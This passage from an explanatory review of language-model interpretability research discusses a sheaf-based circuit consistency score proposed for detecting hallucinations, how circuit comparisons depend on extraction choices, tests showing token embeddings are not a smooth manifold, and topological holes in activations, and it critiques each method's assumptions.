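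They also report that holonomy correlates with robustness to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to fool a network. The correlation was about 0.8 across 20 training runs. After they controlled for accuracy on ordinary images, it fell to between 0.22 and 0.28, and holonomy was no longer a significant predictor.

### Scoring the consistency of a circuit

A circuit is a small set of attention heads and feedforward layers that seems to carry out a particular task. In *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*, Krasnovsky (2025) proposes a score for how coherently a circuit works on a given input, hoping that low scores will reveal made-up answers.

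The score treats the circuit as a cellular sheaf, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges. The comparison map from component u to component v is the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the change in v's output for a small change in u's. If a_u and a_v are their outputs, the inconsistency is:

C = √(Σ ‖J a_u − a_v‖²) / √(Σ (‖a_u‖² + ‖a_v‖²))

The sums run over all edges. To get the final score, 1 + C is divided into an estimate of how much more information the whole circuit carries than its parts do.

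The formula penalises components for having more than one input. Suppose two components output 1 and 2, and a third correctly adds them to get 3. Both Jacobians are 1, so the mismatches on the two edges are 1 − 3 = −2 and 2 − 3 = −1. C is then √(5/23) = 0.47, although nothing has gone wrong. Transformers add outputs in every layer, so a circuit that works correctly could easily look inconsistent. Comparing each output with the sum of its inputs' contributions would fix this case.

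Krasnovsky tested the score only in a simulation of six artificial components with random matrices, not on a trained model. The score falls as noise increases, but the simulation also makes the circuit's two branches less alike as it adds noise, so both parts of the score get worse by design. Krasnovsky proposes comparing questions that have verifiable answers with prompts that tend to cause hallucinations, but leaves that test for later.

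Such a test would also depend on which circuit the researcher chose. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs, then compared the circuits of an ordinary version and a version with 75% of its weights at zero. The two appeared to share many attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes close to chance.

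### Do token embeddings form a smooth surface?

An atlas works best if the data lie on a manifold, a smooth surface whose small patches all look like flat space with the same number of dimensions. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the fixed vectors that tokens start with lie on a manifold.

The test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a manifold, a smooth surface with d dimensions, the count grows roughly as r to the power d, so doubling the distance gives about 4 times as many tokens in two dimensions and 8 times as many in three. On a graph of count against distance with logarithmic axes, the slope is the number of dimensions. A significant change in slope is evidence that the tokens don't lie on a manifold. If the slope rises with distance, that is also evidence against a fibre bundle, a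 looser structure that allows extra dimensions at small scales.

| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle, short distances | Reject fibre bundle, long distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the manifold test. The significance threshold was also one in a thousand, so without a correction for testing every token, chance would produce about as many failures. Robinson and colleagues say their p-values account for multiple testing, and the smallest are well below one in a million, so some of the irregularities are probably real. They may still reflect a sharply curved surface rather than a broken one, because the test has to assume a limit on curvature.

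Ambiguity could cause such irregularities. If the words about rivers and the words about money formed two smooth sheets, "bank" might be the point where the sheets touch. The tokens that fail the fibre bundle test include "affect" and "monitor", which can be nouns or verbs. But many English words are ambiguous, so these examples mean little without the rate of ambiguity among equally common tokens that pass. Most of the tokens that fail are word beginnings or fragments, such as "aunder", which is "launder" without its first letter. Arora and colleagues' result suggests instead that the vector for "bank" lies between its senses, not where they meet.

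If the surface is not locally flat near ambiguous tokens, researchers should be careful with methods that assume it is. A local set of axes might mix two sheets, and a distance measured along the surface might have no clear meaning. This need not affect Javidnia's charts, which describe layer 16, after many attention layers that could have separated the senses.

Robinson and colleagues also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable responses. They prove that under certain conditions almost every possible transformer passes the irregularities on to its output, and they estimate that 97 output tokens would be enough for this to happen in Mistral. The proof shows that the output preserves the shape of the input space, including any points where sheets touch. It doesn't show that the output changes abruptly near those points, and the mapping in the theorem is continuous.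 They did not measure whether responses were less stable. A test could reword prompts that contain irregular tokens, do the same for prompts with regular tokens of similar frequency, and compare how much the answers change.

Other researchers look for holes in the overall shape of the activations. Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2026), in *Hidden Holes*, found that the activations of GPT-style models have less complex shapes by this measure than those of recurrent networks. These holes are different from holonomy, which describes how axes turn along a path. Javidnia rightly warns against inferring one from the other.
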